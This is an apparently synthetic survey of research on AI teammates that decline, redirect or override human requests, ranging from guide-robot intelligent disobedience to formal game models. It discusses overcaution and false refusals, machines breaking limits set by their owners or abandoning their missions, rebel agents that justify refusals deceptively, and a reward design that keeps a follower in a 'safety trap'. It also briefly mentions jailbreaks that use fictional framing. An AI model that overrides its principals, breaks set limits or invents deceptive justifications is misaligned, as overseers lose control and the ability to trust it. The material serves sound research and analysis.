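# Human-AI team performance when the AI teammate can decline or redirect requests

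## What it means for an AI teammate to decline or redirect a request

Guide dogs for blind people learn to obey commands and to refuse some of them. The Seeing Eye explains in *Seeing Eye Dogs* that the handler listens to the traffic at a kerb and gives the command "forward" when the cars are moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that enter the crossing, such as those turning right on red or running the light, and refuses to step off the kerb if one comes. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience, which the Israel Guide Dog Center defines in *What Is Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) as a judgment call that goes against the handler's direct command when safety is at risk. Pilot Dogs, in *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), teaches handlers how to respond to a "traffic check", its term for any action a dog takes to avoid a moving vehicle.

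An AI teammate is a software agent or robot that works with people towards a shared goal and has some say in how the work proceeds. Most designers of cooperative AI have aimed for obedience, but Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that this can be counterproductive or unsafe, and that a machine which only follows orders has less to contribute to a team. It is not obvious whether people work better with a partner that can refuse, propose something else or disagree. Researchers who build robots and software agents have taken up the example of a guide dog that refuses to lead its handler in front of a car. The dog has to notice the car and judge it correctly, and the handler has to recognise the halt as a warning rather than distraction. If the dog also stopped for every parked van, the handler would be safe but would never get across the road.

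An AI teammate declines a request when it refuses to carry it out, with or without giving a reason. It redirects a request when it responds with an alternative, a partial fulfilment or a changed plan. A person overrides a refusal by going ahead despite it. A false refusal occurs when the AI declines a request it should have carried out, and a missed refusal occurs when it carries out one it should have declined.

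### The range of responses

The mildest way for an AI teammate to depart from obedience is to ask a question. When a contractor tells a robot to fetch one more plank for the floor, the robot can ask where to get it. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot that does not ask, leaves the house and rips a board off the neighbour's fence. A somewhat stronger response is to object and then comply. Prescribing software might warn a physician that a dose looks wrong, then file the order once the physician confirms it. Briggs and colleagues also describe a laboratory robot that protested when people told it to knock over a tower of cans, but knocked it over after they had repeated the order three times.

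A machine can also delay, offer an alternative, or comply only in part. A warehouse robot told to cross an aisle might wait until a forklift has passed. *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) describes a similar delay outside the workplace, in which a semi-autonomous wheelchair slows down at a congested road while its driver keeps pressing the accelerator. The paper's intelligent cane offers an alternative by directing its user to another route when the chosen one is blocked. A hospital delivery robot would do the same if a porter sent it down a closed corridor and it proposed the service lift. An office assistant asked to summarize some personnel files and send the summary to an outside address might comply in part by writing the summary but not sending it.

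An AI teammate can also refuse outright. One of the ten short cases in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) is an assistant that refuses to prepare phishing emails and mail them to a database of users. The user can still write the emails unaided. Blocking removes this freedom, because the machine prevents an action the person is trying to take. In Mirsky's example, a surgical robot detects unexpected bleeding and pauses a human operator's suturing.

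This ordering measures how far the machine departs from the request and does not predict how well people will take the departure or how much good it will do. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that when a request is improper, a robot that only asks for clarification can have a bad influence on the requester and bystanders, which makes the mild response the riskier one.

Studies also define these categories differently. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,200 responses from 16 language models to requests, nearly all of them designed to be harmful. They judged each response by what it delivered, since a model can say it is refusing and then answer anyway. They found that 17% of the responses complied fully and 4% complied in part. The rest counted as non-compliance, except for a few that a safety filter had cut off. Some non-compliant responses withheld what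 the user wanted but gave substantial help of another kind, and the study coded these separately from responses that only offered to help with something else. Another researcher could reasonably call the first kind redirection. Comparing refusal rates across studies therefore means little unless the reader knows how each study defined its categories.

### Why a malfunction is not a refusal

Suppose a factory robot arm stops moving just after a worker tells it to continue. Its motor may have failed, its speech software may have misheard the command, or its sensors may have detected a hand in the way. The worker sees the same motionless arm in every case, but the robot has refused the command only if it stopped because of the hand.

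Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, warn against conflating mere failure to conform with true disobedience, which they say requires the agent to have some understanding of the instruction it violates. Later writers have mostly agreed. Mirsky calls the behaviour of the arm with the broken motor "perceived disobedience". *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), a game-theoretic treatment, starts from the premise that an agent must be able to understand and obey directives before it can selectively override them. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the same idea to rules. An agent that did not know about a rule may violate it, but only an intentional violation is disobedience.

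An older, looser term, "rebel agents", is still in use. Aha and Coman (2017) use it for AI agents that can object to or reject the goals and courses of action that others assign to them. Mirsky and Stone point out that Coman and Aha's later account also covers unintentional disobedience, including cases where the machine misunderstood the command. Intelligent disobedience is narrower because designers build it in on purpose, and the machine departs from the instruction for the sake of the person who gave it.

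Mirsky treats a machine's refusal as disobedience toward its user, even if one could say the machine is obeying the developers who programmed it to refuse. This seems right for studying teams, since the user is the one who has to work with the refusal.

Arnold and colleagues' condition is hard to apply, however, because nobody can observe understanding directly. Observers often have to rely on the reason the machine gives, which may be false. When Li and colleagues label a refusal "capacity-based", for instance, they record only that the model claimed to lack an ability, whether or not it did. Experiments face a similar problem, because participants who mistake a deliberate refusal for a fault are rating what they believe is a broken machine.

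Honest reports of inability are a borderline case of declining. When a robot declines to fetch a sandwich because its battery is empty, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues count this as deliberate non-compliance, though they add that such a robot has no real choice. Briggs and colleagues regard inability as an uncontroversial ground for rejecting a command and write that the dispute is about the other grounds.

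### Three reasons for declining

An AI teammate often declines a request because it has information that the person lacks. *Why robots need to be able to say no*, an essay in The Conversation, describes a forgetful owner who tells an elder-care robot to wash clothes that have just come out of the washer, and a distracted one who orders a household robot to run the garbage disposal with spoons and knives stuck in it. Other examples are the guide dog and a scene that Briggs and colleagues write as an alternative to an Isaac Asimov story. In the scene, an engineer sends a robot to collect selenium from a particular sector, the robot answers that geological charts indicate volcanic activity there, and the engineer names some other sectors. The refusal lasts for two lines of dialogue, and the mission goes ahead. Briggs and colleagues consider this typical of cooperative talk, in which "no" is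 the usual starting point for clearing up a misunderstanding.

A request may instead break a rule or a moral norm. Someone who asks an assistant for help with phishing emails already knows what they are for, so information from the assistant will not change the request. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues describe a taxi passenger who orders an illegal U-turn and argues that the street is empty and has no cameras. The taxi declines because the turn would be illegal even with nobody watching. In a companion case, the passenger needs to reach a hospital and forces the turn. In such cases, the two sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do, so it becomes important to settle who has the final say.

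The third reason is a more urgent task. In another of the ten cases, a patient asks a nurse robot for a glass of water while a patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. The request for water is reasonable, but the other patient needs the robot more.

Real cases can mix these reasons, as the nurse robot's does if the thirsty patient cannot see the other bed. A rough way to separate them is to ask whether the person would withdraw the request if they had the machine's information. The blind handler would, the phishing author would not, and the thirsty patient might.

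The reason for declining also determines what counts as a good result. When the dog refuses to cross, a correct refusal serves the handler's own goal, so the result should be judged by that goal. A correct refusal to send phishing emails works against the goal of the person who asked, so a researcher who scores only that person's output will record a failure. For the nurse robot, it makes sense to measure results across the whole ward. Findings from one of these situations may not apply to the others, even if the robot uses the same words in all of them.

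### Trust, reliance, coordination and team performance

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US National Academies committee, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, a definition it takes from the engineers John Lee and Katrina See. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does, such as following, checking, overriding or ignoring the machine. Trust affects reliance, but so do self-confidence, workload and the demands of the task, and a person who distrusts a system may still have to use it.

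Coordination concerns "the timing or arrangement of joint decisions", a phrase the National Academies committee quotes. For example, a warning about a dose causes little disruption while the prescription is still on the screen, but much more once the pharmacy has filled it. The committee distinguishes coordination from cooperation, in which team members negotiate differing goals. Team performance is the quality, speed or safety of the joint result, and researchers have to measure it separately from how anyone felt about the work.

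Users can trust an AI teammate more when it never objects, even if its silence makes their work more dangerous. In an invented example, a physician writes 100 prescriptions, ten of which contain a dangerous dose. One version of the prescribing software files them all without comment. A second version objects to twelve, of which nine are dangerous and three are fine. If the physician heeds every objection, one dangerous prescription gets through and three patients wait unnecessarily for their drugs. With the silent version, all ten dangerous prescriptions get through. Yet a questionnaire about trust, given at the end of the day before anyone has come to harm, could easily favour the silent version because it was quick and never contradicted the physician.

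The effect of the AI's objections depends largely on how the physician relies on them. A physician who overrides all twelve lets through ten dangerous prescriptions, the same number as with the silent software, and loses time as well. A physician who checks each objection and overrides only the three mistaken ones lets through one dangerous prescription. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review studies of appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They note that a person may place high trust in a system that agrees with them without having assessed its advice. Research that the National Academies committee reviews also links explanations to higher trust, with a risk of over-reliance even when they give the person no meaningful new information.

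A low trust score straight after a refusal is also weak evidence that the refusal was a mistake. The committee observes that people may distrust an AI system because it acts on a broader range of information than they have, rather than because it performs badly. Every justified refusal of the guide-dog type starts from such a gap in information.

The word "team" also covers different arrangements in this research. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 experiments on human-AI teaming and found that they studied performance most often, followed by trust. But *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a full-text review of 86 papers from the field, found that 27 concerned one person with one AI and only 23 concerned a group of human peers. Of the 27 one-to-one papers, 14 still described their outcomes or claims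 in terms such as teamwork or coordination. Studies of one person's reliance on an AI do not show, for example, whether four nurses will speak up to one another when the AI objects.

Evidence about machines that refuse requests comes from several kinds of research, each of which can support only certain claims. Conceptual accounts explain when a refusal would be justified but don't test whether any team benefits. Formal models and simulations show when refusing improves results, but their findings depend on assumptions about what the machine knows and how often the person errs. In vignette experiments, people read or watch an interaction and rate it, so the ratings reflect the attitudes of onlookers who have no work to finish. Studies of how a machine words its refusal often have the same limit. Experiments in which people carry out a task with a refusing partner can measure reliance and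 performance directly, though usually in a short session with little at stake. Group experiments also capture how people affect one another. Hospital and aviation records capture real consequences, but the places that installed a blocking system may differ from the others in many other ways. Logs and tests of AI assistants show how often the assistants refuse and sometimes what users do next, but they usually don't record the harm a refusal prevented or the work lost because of it.

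## Accounts of when an AI teammate should decline

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes robot control software that separates understanding a request, such as "Could you deliver the package?", from agreeing to it. The robot accepts a command only if five conditions hold: it knows how to do the task, it is physically able to do it, it is free to do it now, the person has the standing to ask, and the task does not violate a norm.

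Standing is the least obvious of these conditions, and Briggs and colleagues later described two robots that misjudge it. One follows a stranger who stops it in the street and says "please follow me". The other follows a care home resident to their room when it should have stayed in the common area. The second robot does work for the person asking, so it has to check whether the request falls within its current duties as well as who is speaking.

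For standing and permissibility, Briggs and Scheutz wrote a logical rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a person's goal if it is obliged to achieve it and has no permission to leave it undone. Obligations come from roles. The robot is obliged to do what a supervisor wants, except for certain goals that only an administrator can set. Permission comes from safety. The robot may decline an action that might harm anyone, including the robot itself, and it declines whenever it has this permission.

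Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the software on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing on a table. A person tells it to walk forward. The robot does not yet believe that walking is dangerous, so it adopts the goal. Its walking routine then checks the sonar, finds no surface ahead and fails, and the robot explains that there is "no support ahead". When the person repeats the command, the robot already believes that there is no surface ahead. Its rules now classify the walk as unsafe, and it refuses without trying. The person then promises to catch it. This promise counts as an exception to the rule about edges, so the robot walks forward at the next command.

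The explanation told the person which condition had failed, so the person could supply what was missing. Ackerman, in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, presents this as the main benefit of explaining a refusal. Ackerman also points out that the robot treats an action as acceptable if it does not know the action is dangerous. The first command shows the risk, because the robot's reasoning allowed the walk and only the sonar stopped it. With a worse sensor, the robot would have failed to refuse. The robot also accepted the promise without checking it, so a false promise would have worked just as well.

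The 2015 rule has no step for weighing one harm against another. Briggs and colleagues imagine a version of the Asimov story in which the robot warns that vapours at the selenium deposit will probably damage it. The engineer answers that the crew may die without the selenium, and the robot goes. The danger to the robot hasn't changed, but the engineer has given a reason that outweighs it. Under the rule, possible harm to the robot would be enough to drop the goal unless someone had written a suitable exception.

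### Looking beyond the next command

Suppose a blind handler is walking to a pharmacy and tells a guide robot to turn left. The turn itself is safe, but the street leads to a crossing the handler cannot use safely. All five of Briggs and Scheutz's conditions hold for the left turn, so a robot that checked only the current command would take it. Mirsky uses a case like this to distinguish command rejection, which depends on a single instruction, from intelligent disobedience, which also depends on the plan the instruction serves.

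Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, divide intelligent disobedience into five steps. The robot starts with its global objectives, which are standing aims such as keeping the handler safe. It then identifies the local objective, which is what the handler wants at the moment, such as reaching a pharmacy. Next, in plan recognition, it works out how the handler intends to get there. If two routes begin with the same left turn, it has to find out which one the handler has in mind, possibly by asking. In the consistency check, it compares the recognised plan with its objectives and finds, in this example, that a crossing on the route would endanger the handler. The last step is mediation, in which the robot decides what to do about the conflict. It can propose another route while the handler is still at the corner, and if the handler keeps to the original one, it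 can stop at the crossing.

Mirsky and Stone do not count every safety restriction as intelligent disobedience. A smart wheelchair that will not drive into a wall is following a fixed constraint and does not need to know where its user is going. The guide robot does need some idea of where its handler is going, so it can misjudge the handler's plan. If the handler has arranged to meet a friend at the crossing and walk over together, the plan is safe, and refusing to turn left would be a false refusal.

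The robot therefore faces a trade-off over when to object. At the corner, the handler has plenty of time to discuss the route, but the robot is partly guessing about the plan. At the kerb, the robot can be much surer of the danger, but by then the handler has walked several blocks for nothing. A proposal works well at the corner because the handler can correct a wrong guess in one sentence.

Physically stopping the handler is harder. Mirsky and Stone want the robot to make the final decision in certain hazardous situations, which means using enough force to stop a person without hurting them. The robot also has to predict how the person will react. A gentle correction might be enough for someone drifting off the pavement, but a passing car requires an emergency brake.

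Mirsky and Stone suggest judging the consistency check partly by how many conflicts the robot resolves without disobeying. This measure would count conflicts resolved by a well-timed question, which a count of refusals would miss. However, it would need to be paired with a separate measure of safety, because a robot could also resolve conflicts by giving in. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* builds the safety objective and the consistency check into a formal model.

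### Mirsky's scale of agency

Mirsky (2025) examines how disobedience changes as a machine gains more freedom to act. The paper adapts the levels used for self-driving cars into a scale from L0 to L5 and describes a form of disobedience for each level.

| Level | What the agent does by itself | What disobedience amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| L0: no autonomy | Repeats a fixed routine | Nothing deliberate, though a fault may look like disobedience |
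| L1: support | Makes suggestions for a person to approve | Stepping in with help or a question unasked |
| L2: occasional autonomy | Carries out well-defined sub-tasks | Ignoring an instruction, as when a robot vacuum will not drive on towards a small animal |
| L3: limited autonomy | Runs the task in some conditions and hands it back in others | Taking control from the person for a time |
| L4: full autonomy under constraints | Runs continuously within set limits, subject to human override | Breaking those limits |
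| L5: full autonomy | Runs in all conditions without oversight | Rejecting its mission |

A guide dog is at L2 when it refuses to step off the kerb and at L3 when it pulls its handler around an obstacle. Mirsky finds that existing L3 machines are mostly vehicles that travel on land, under water or in the air. Navigation has clear goals and well-defined rules, and sensors give quick feedback. In surgery, teaching or mental health care, a machine would have to interpret more complicated intentions, and feedback on whether it was right might take a long time to arrive. These differences are a good reason to be cautious about applying conclusions from guide robots to hospitals.

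Up to L3, the scale mostly tracks how much control the machine takes from the person it works with. By Mirsky's definition, a person at L1 still decides whether to accept a correction, but one of the paper's L1 examples is a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. This example belongs higher on the scale because the machine overrules its user.

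L4 is a bigger problem because neither machine in Mirsky's examples refuses a request. One is a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to remove explosive material during a fire, and the other is an autonomous car that exceeds its speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis. The passenger would probably be glad of the extra speed. Both machines are disobeying whoever set their limits, such as the manufacturer, the warehouse owner or the state.

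Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues describe a robot taxi that refuses to make an illegal U-turn for a passenger who needs to get to a hospital. Mirsky's car responds to much the same conflict in the opposite way, breaking its limits to help its passenger. Both responses count as disobedience in their respective papers, but a study that found people were happy with the taxi's refusal would not show whether they wanted cars that speed in emergencies.

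It is also unclear whether a designer could build L4 disobedience on purpose. If the designer has written an emergency exception into the warehouse robot's limits, the robot is still obeying its instructions when it breaks the fence. Without one, the robot has made up its own exception, and the people outside can no longer rely on the fence.

The scale is inconsistent at L5. Mirsky assumes that an agent at any level above L0 adheres to its persistent mission, the lasting goal that people built it to pursue. But disobedience at L5 means abandoning that mission, as when a digital agronomist switches a farm to a type of plant that its mission does not cover. L2 and L3 are the useful levels for studying teams, because there the agent opposes something that a particular person has asked for or is doing.

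### Rebel agents

Machines that reject their missions fit better in the literature on rebel agents. According to *R-HTN* (2026), which presents a planning system of this kind, Coman and Muñoz-Avila coined the term in 2014 for computer game characters. They wanted characters to behave more sensibly when a player's command conflicted with the character's own motivations.

Aha and Coman (2017), in *The AI Rebellion*, extended the idea to AI agents in general and classified rebellion by whose behaviour it concerns and who starts the exchange. Refusing a request, as when a nurse robot declines to fetch water, is "non-compliance", which concerns the agent's own behaviour and responds to someone else's demand. An agent can also object unprompted to what another person is doing, as when a nurse robot warns a nurse about the wrong syringe.

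Aha and Coman allow for a wide range of motives, so a rebel agent might refuse a task because it is unsafe, would overburden the rest of the team, or makes poor use of the agent's abilities. Mirsky and Stone point out that some of these motives are egoistic. A robot might take a detour to refuel, which helps its user indirectly, or to collect research data, which may not help the user at all. The agents in *R-HTN* are closer to intelligent disobedience, since they follow built-in directives and change their plans to avoid violating them while still trying to do what the user intended.

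The rebel-agent framework includes a stage that Mirsky and Stone's five steps lack. In "post-rebellion", the agent responds to people's reactions by repeating or dropping its objection, and tries to repair the relationship. Aha and Coman hypothesize that trust can even rise after a refusal, depending on what caused it and how everyone behaved afterwards. If they are right, an experiment that ends at the refusal will miss part of the effect.

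*AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) adds a more troubling ability, "counternarrative intelligence", which lets an agent justify its rebellion "either sincerely or deceptively". A teammate that can invent reasons for refusing would be very hard to work with, because the person could no longer use the stated reason to judge whether the refusal was correct.

### Responsible non-compliance

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue that a machine that refuses a request must justify the refusal, that people must be able to override it in at least some situations, and that someone must keep track of the security risks and of who becomes liable. The machine checks, in order, whether the request is feasible, whether it is safe, whether it breaks a law or moral norm, and whether it is an efficient use of the machine's time. It should run these checks only when there is some cause for concern, because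 questioning every command would slow the work down.

The machine must justify a refusal by showing why it could not have decided otherwise. For a safety refusal, it must provide a safety analysis. For a refusal based on a norm, it should give the norm and the reason for it. A user who wants to override the refusal must then prove that they have the authority and accept liability for the result. If the objection is based on law or ethics, the user must also argue the point with the machine.

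Whether a user can override a refusal depends on the reason for it. Nobody can override a refusal when the action is impossible. Slavkovik and colleagues would also forbid overrides when the action endangers bystanders, who have not agreed to the risk. If the action would damage the machine or interrupt more important work, they would allow an override in an emergency. They would generally allow overrides for illegal, antisocial or unethical requests, because they view machines as tools that extend a person's will. They class the assistant's refusal to send phishing emails as a moral objection, so the user could override it by accepting liability. This is awkward because the recipients, like bystanders, have not agreed to the risk.

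The paper is inconsistent about the guide robot. It first groups the robot's refusal at the crossing with cases in which the user should have no choice, but later argues that users should be able to override refusals made for their own safety, giving the example of a surgeon who considers a risky approach necessary. The surgeon knows the risk and accepts it, while the blind handler must rely on the robot to detect a car. The handler is therefore in more danger when overriding the robot, but also more exposed to its mistakes.

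Any scheme that ties the right to override a refusal to the reason for refusing has a further problem, because the machine determines which reason applies. If an industrial robot mistakes a coat on a hook for a worker, it will refuse to move on the ground that a bystander is in danger. The operator cannot override a refusal made on that ground, so the mistake that causes the false refusal also prevents the operator from correcting it.

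### The case for a tool

These accounts mostly treat the ability to refuse as part of what makes a machine a good partner. However, Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the book *Human-Centered AI*, that designers should stop modelling machines on human partners. Shneiderman prefers "tele-bots", devices that people control but that may still automate a great deal. For example, a drone can hover or return to its take-off point by itself while its operator remains in charge, and a surgeon guides the da Vinci surgical robot's instruments from a console.

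Part of Shneiderman's argument is that designers who imitate human teammates may neglect what computers do better. One team, for example, designed a rescue robot that sent its operators text descriptions of its camera's view, when a photograph would have given them more information, and faster. Shneiderman also quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who concluded that "robots fail as teammates" because people expect them to fill a human role and react badly when the robots cannot.

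Applied to refusal, this argument favours a machine that shows the person the danger and leaves the decision to them. That may well be the better design for a physician. Prescribing software could display the dose next to the patient's weight and kidney function, and the physician would see the mistake without having to argue with the software. The design works less well for a blind person when a car is two seconds away. Mirsky and Stone make a similar point about electronic canes and smartphone guides, which can advise their users but cannot stop them. Showing the danger works better than refusing when the person can perceive the information and has time to take it in.

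A machine does not have to be a teammate to refuse, either. The wheelchair that will not hit a wall is plainly a tool, and Slavkovik and colleagues defend refusal while regarding machines as tools. But Shneiderman's argument does change what experiments should compare. A refusing machine may easily do better than one that silently carries out a dangerous order, so experiments should also test whether it does better than one that gives a clear warning and then obeys.

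Shneiderman's other main argument is that a computer cannot be legally or morally liable, so describing it as a partner can obscure which people are. Mirsky accepts that it becomes harder to say who is responsible once machines can overrule people. Mirsky and Stone answer that designers who allow a robot to override its handler become accountable for the robot's decisions. Slavkovik and colleagues add that users take on liability when they force the machine to comply. These replies keep responsibility with people, but a manufacturer could abuse them by making its machine refuse too readily, knowing that each impatient user who overrides it takes on the liability.

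The ability to refuse also gives attackers a new target. Mirsky notes that people already get around the safety rules of language models by presenting harmful requests as fiction. If a machine can set aside instructions for a good enough reason, an attacker can try to give it a false reason to set aside its safeguards. Mirsky proposes a second layer of protection, "Level-2 guardrails", to stop people from subverting the disobedience mechanism, but does not explain how to build these guardrails. For the robot on the table, one such guardrail might be to check that the person is close enough to catch it.

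The first of Mirsky's three conditions for research on machines that disobey is that the machine and its human teammates fully share their objectives, as a guide robot and its handler do. This makes the problem manageable, but it excludes requests like the phishing emails, which the machine refuses because it does not share the user's aim. The second condition is that designers clearly define the limits within which the machine may act alone, which is hard to reconcile with the L4 robot that breaks its fence.

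Mirsky's third condition is that human designers keep ultimate control. For a surgical robot that can act by itself in an emergency, the developers would set the thresholds for its decisions, within regulators' rules. This addresses the fear of a machine that nobody controls, but it gives no control to the surgeon working with the robot. Slavkovik and colleagues' demand for an override is meant to fill that gap. Under Mirsky's condition alone, a surgeon whose robot had wrongly halted an operation could complain to the manufacturer afterwards but might have no way to finish the operation.

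## Formal models and simulations of the value of refusal

An AI teammate can help a team even if most of its refusals are mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people send it 100 requests, two of which are harmful. It declines 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The team loses 50 minutes of work for each harmful request the AI carries out, and someone spends one minute reading and dealing with each refusal.

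On average, the AI declines 1.8 harmful requests and 4.9 harmless ones. The correct refusals save 1.8 × 50 = 90 minutes and all 6.7 refusals together take 6.7 minutes, so the team gains about 83 minutes compared with an AI that always obeys. But because 73% of the refusals (4.9 of 6.7) are false, anyone who judged the AI by its typical refusal would think it was useless.

If people override 90% of refusals without checking them, the refusals that stand prevent only 0.18 harms, worth 9 minutes. All 6.7 refusals still take up time, so the gain falls to about 2 minutes.

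In general, let p be the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests that the AI declines, f the share of harmless requests that it declines, and v the share of refusals that people override. If a harm costs H and a refusal costs c, the average gain per request is:

G = (1 − v) · p · d · H − c · [p · d + (1 − p) · f]

The team breaks even when:

(1 − v) · q · H = c, where q = p · d / [p · d + (1 − p) · f]

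In the example, q, the share of refusals that are correct, is 27%. If nobody overrides the AI, refusing saves time overall as long as a harm wastes more than about 3.7 minutes. If people override 90% of refusals, that threshold rises to about 37 minutes. If a harm wastes 50 minutes, the AI becomes a net burden once people override about 93% of its refusals.

| Change to the example | Harms prevented | Refusals | Gain in minutes |
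|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 6.7 | 83 |
| People override 90% of refusals | 0.18 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Only one request in 500 is harmful | 0.18 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Each false refusal costs 10 minutes | 1.8 | 6.7 | 39 |

The most generous assumption here is that a false refusal wastes one minute. If the refused task stays undone, the loss could be much larger, and at 18 minutes per false refusal the gain disappears. The example also leaves out any effect of false refusals on how people respond to the next refusal, which only experiments with people can measure. The 90% override rate is also invented, though hospital records contain real ones.

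People who overrode only the false refusals, however, would keep all 90 minutes of savings. In the formula, a refusal that one click can override is also the same as a warning followed by obedience. The clear warning that Shneiderman prefers would therefore differ only in how often people ignore it and how much time it takes.

### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

The formula takes the AI's behaviour as given. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, by Hornig and Mirsky, instead works out what a perfectly informed assistant would do if it always maximised its reward.

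In this two-player game, a leader, such as a blind handler, proposes an action, and a follower, such as a guide robot, obeys or disobeys. Game theorists call a game with this order of play a Stackelberg game. The action goes ahead if the follower obeys; otherwise nothing changes and the leader proposes again. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or comes to harm.

Each action either reaches the goal, harms the leader or does neither. The follower can tell these apart. The leader can recognise actions that reach the goal but cannot tell harmful actions from neutral ones. The leader earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for being harmed. The follower earns 1 point for each harmful action it blocks and loses 1 for each harmless one. It earns nothing when the leader reaches the goal.

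In the single-step solution, the follower blocks harmful actions and obeys all others. If an action that reaches the goal is available, the leader proposes it and the follower obeys, earning the leader 1 and the follower 0. If no such action is available, the leader earns 0 whatever they propose, because the follower blocks any harmful action and the others don't reach the goal.

Hornig and Mirsky analyze longer games by reasoning backwards from the last step. They find that the handler can get stuck in what they call a safety trap, a set of states in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another state in the set. For example, a handler might be in a courtyard whose only exit opens onto a motorway. Whenever the handler heads for the exit, the robot blocks the way and earns a point. Every other step leads to another part of the courtyard, so the handler stays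 safe but never gets home.

The designers reward the follower with a point for each harmful proposal it blocks, but give it nothing for helping the leader reach the goal. It therefore does best in a trap, where it can keep blocking harmful proposals forever. Given a choice between a street that leads home and one that leads into the courtyard, the robot would choose the courtyard, even without any wish to hold the handler captive.

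Hornig and Mirsky argue that a sensible leader can avoid the trap. When an action that reaches the goal is available, the leader can keep proposing it, and the follower loses a point with each refusal until it gives in. They conclude that optimal play follows a safe path to the goal if one exists. Their argument is most convincing one step from the goal, where the leader recognises the right action. Farther from the goal, a leader might pick a harmless step that leads into the trap, and the follower would lose a point by objecting. The proof needs a leader who can keep to actions that may lead to the goal.

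Changing the rewards would be safer than relying on the leader. If the follower earned nothing for a correct block but lost a point for each false refusal and each harm it allowed, it would still block exactly the harmful actions, but it would no longer gain more from a trap than from the goal. A small reward for reaching the goal would then make it prefer the goal. However, the follower would need to know what the goal is, and Hornig and Mirsky consider it an advantage of their design that the follower can attend to safety alone.

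People can make the same mistake when they evaluate a machine that refuses requests. A hospital that rated prescribing software by the number of dangerous orders it stopped would give the best rating to the software whose users placed the largest number of dangerous orders.

The game also assumes a fixed environment. At a real kerb, the car drives past and the same command becomes safe a few seconds later, so a refusal often needs to last only a moment. The game further assumes that the follower never makes a mistake, which matters most inside a trap. If the follower missed one harmful proposal in ten, as the AI in the opening example does, a leader who made twenty harmful proposals would have a 12% chance of escaping harm.

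The leader in the game also differs from a blind handler in never mistaking a harmful action for one that reaches the goal. A handler makes that mistake by saying "forward" in front of a car they haven't heard.

### Refusing compared with finding another way

The follower in the game can only obey or disobey, but some agents in the *R-HTN* simulations could also change their plans. Five drones flew toward assigned destinations on a 20-by-20 grid with ten hazard zones, which moved in most runs. Compliant drones flew straight through the zones. A second type gave up its goal if its next move would take it into a zone, and a third type flew around the zones.

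The compliant drones reached 2 to 3 of the five goals on average, the drones that stopped reached 2 to 2.5, and the drones that went around reached 4 to 4.5. Compliant drones broke the rule about hazard zones four to six times per run, and the other two types never did. Stopping therefore improved safety but slightly reduced the number of goals reached, while rerouting improved safety and greatly increased that number.

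The size of the advantage depends on how the simulation was set up. Each drone had 38 points of energy, and moving into or out of a zone used 20, so flying through a single zone could drain it. The zones never completely closed off a destination, although a zone could cover it. A drone that stopped also got no help, though a real operator might have directed it around the zone. The simulation still gives a good reason to test redirection separately from refusal, because testing only machines that stop could make disobedience look less useful than it is.

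### Correcting a person's slips

A robot can also improve on its orders without extra information about the world, because people make mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this possibility with a robot that receives an order in each round and then takes whatever action it thinks best. The robot redirects requests without announcing a refusal or explaining itself.

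The robot and the person want the same thing. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and noise for a delivery robot. The person knows the weights, and the robot has to infer them from the person's orders. The person usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of ordering an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value and β measures how erratic the person is. At β = 0 the person always orders the best action, and as β grows the orders become closer to random.

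Milli and colleagues define the robot's "autonomy advantage" as the extra value it expects to produce compared with following the order. The advantage is zero whenever the robot obeys, so the robot can gain only by sometimes disobeying. They prove that a robot which acts on the average of its updated beliefs about the person's preference weights never does worse, in expectation, than an obedient one. It does better unless the person's orders are always best.

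A long series of orders is better evidence of what a person wants than the latest order alone. Suppose someone who cares about quiet orders the quiet route on nine mornings and the noisy route on the tenth. An obedient robot takes the noisy route, but a robot that considers all ten orders may conclude that the last one was a slip.

An erratic person has more to gain in the long run from a robot that can decline orders, but their orders are poorer evidence, so the robot takes longer to learn. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best.

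All this depends on the robot having the right list of features. If the parcel on the tenth morning was urgent and the robot has no feature for urgency, it mistakes the order for a slip and overrules a good decision. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less damage. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still reached the full advantage eventually.

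The paper proposes a way for the robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to choose the same action. Milli and colleagues use maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the weights that make the observed order most probable, so the robot's choice should nearly always match the order if the list is complete. If they often differ, the list probably cannot account for what the person wants, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, robots with this check did better than unchecked ones when features were missing and equally well when none were.

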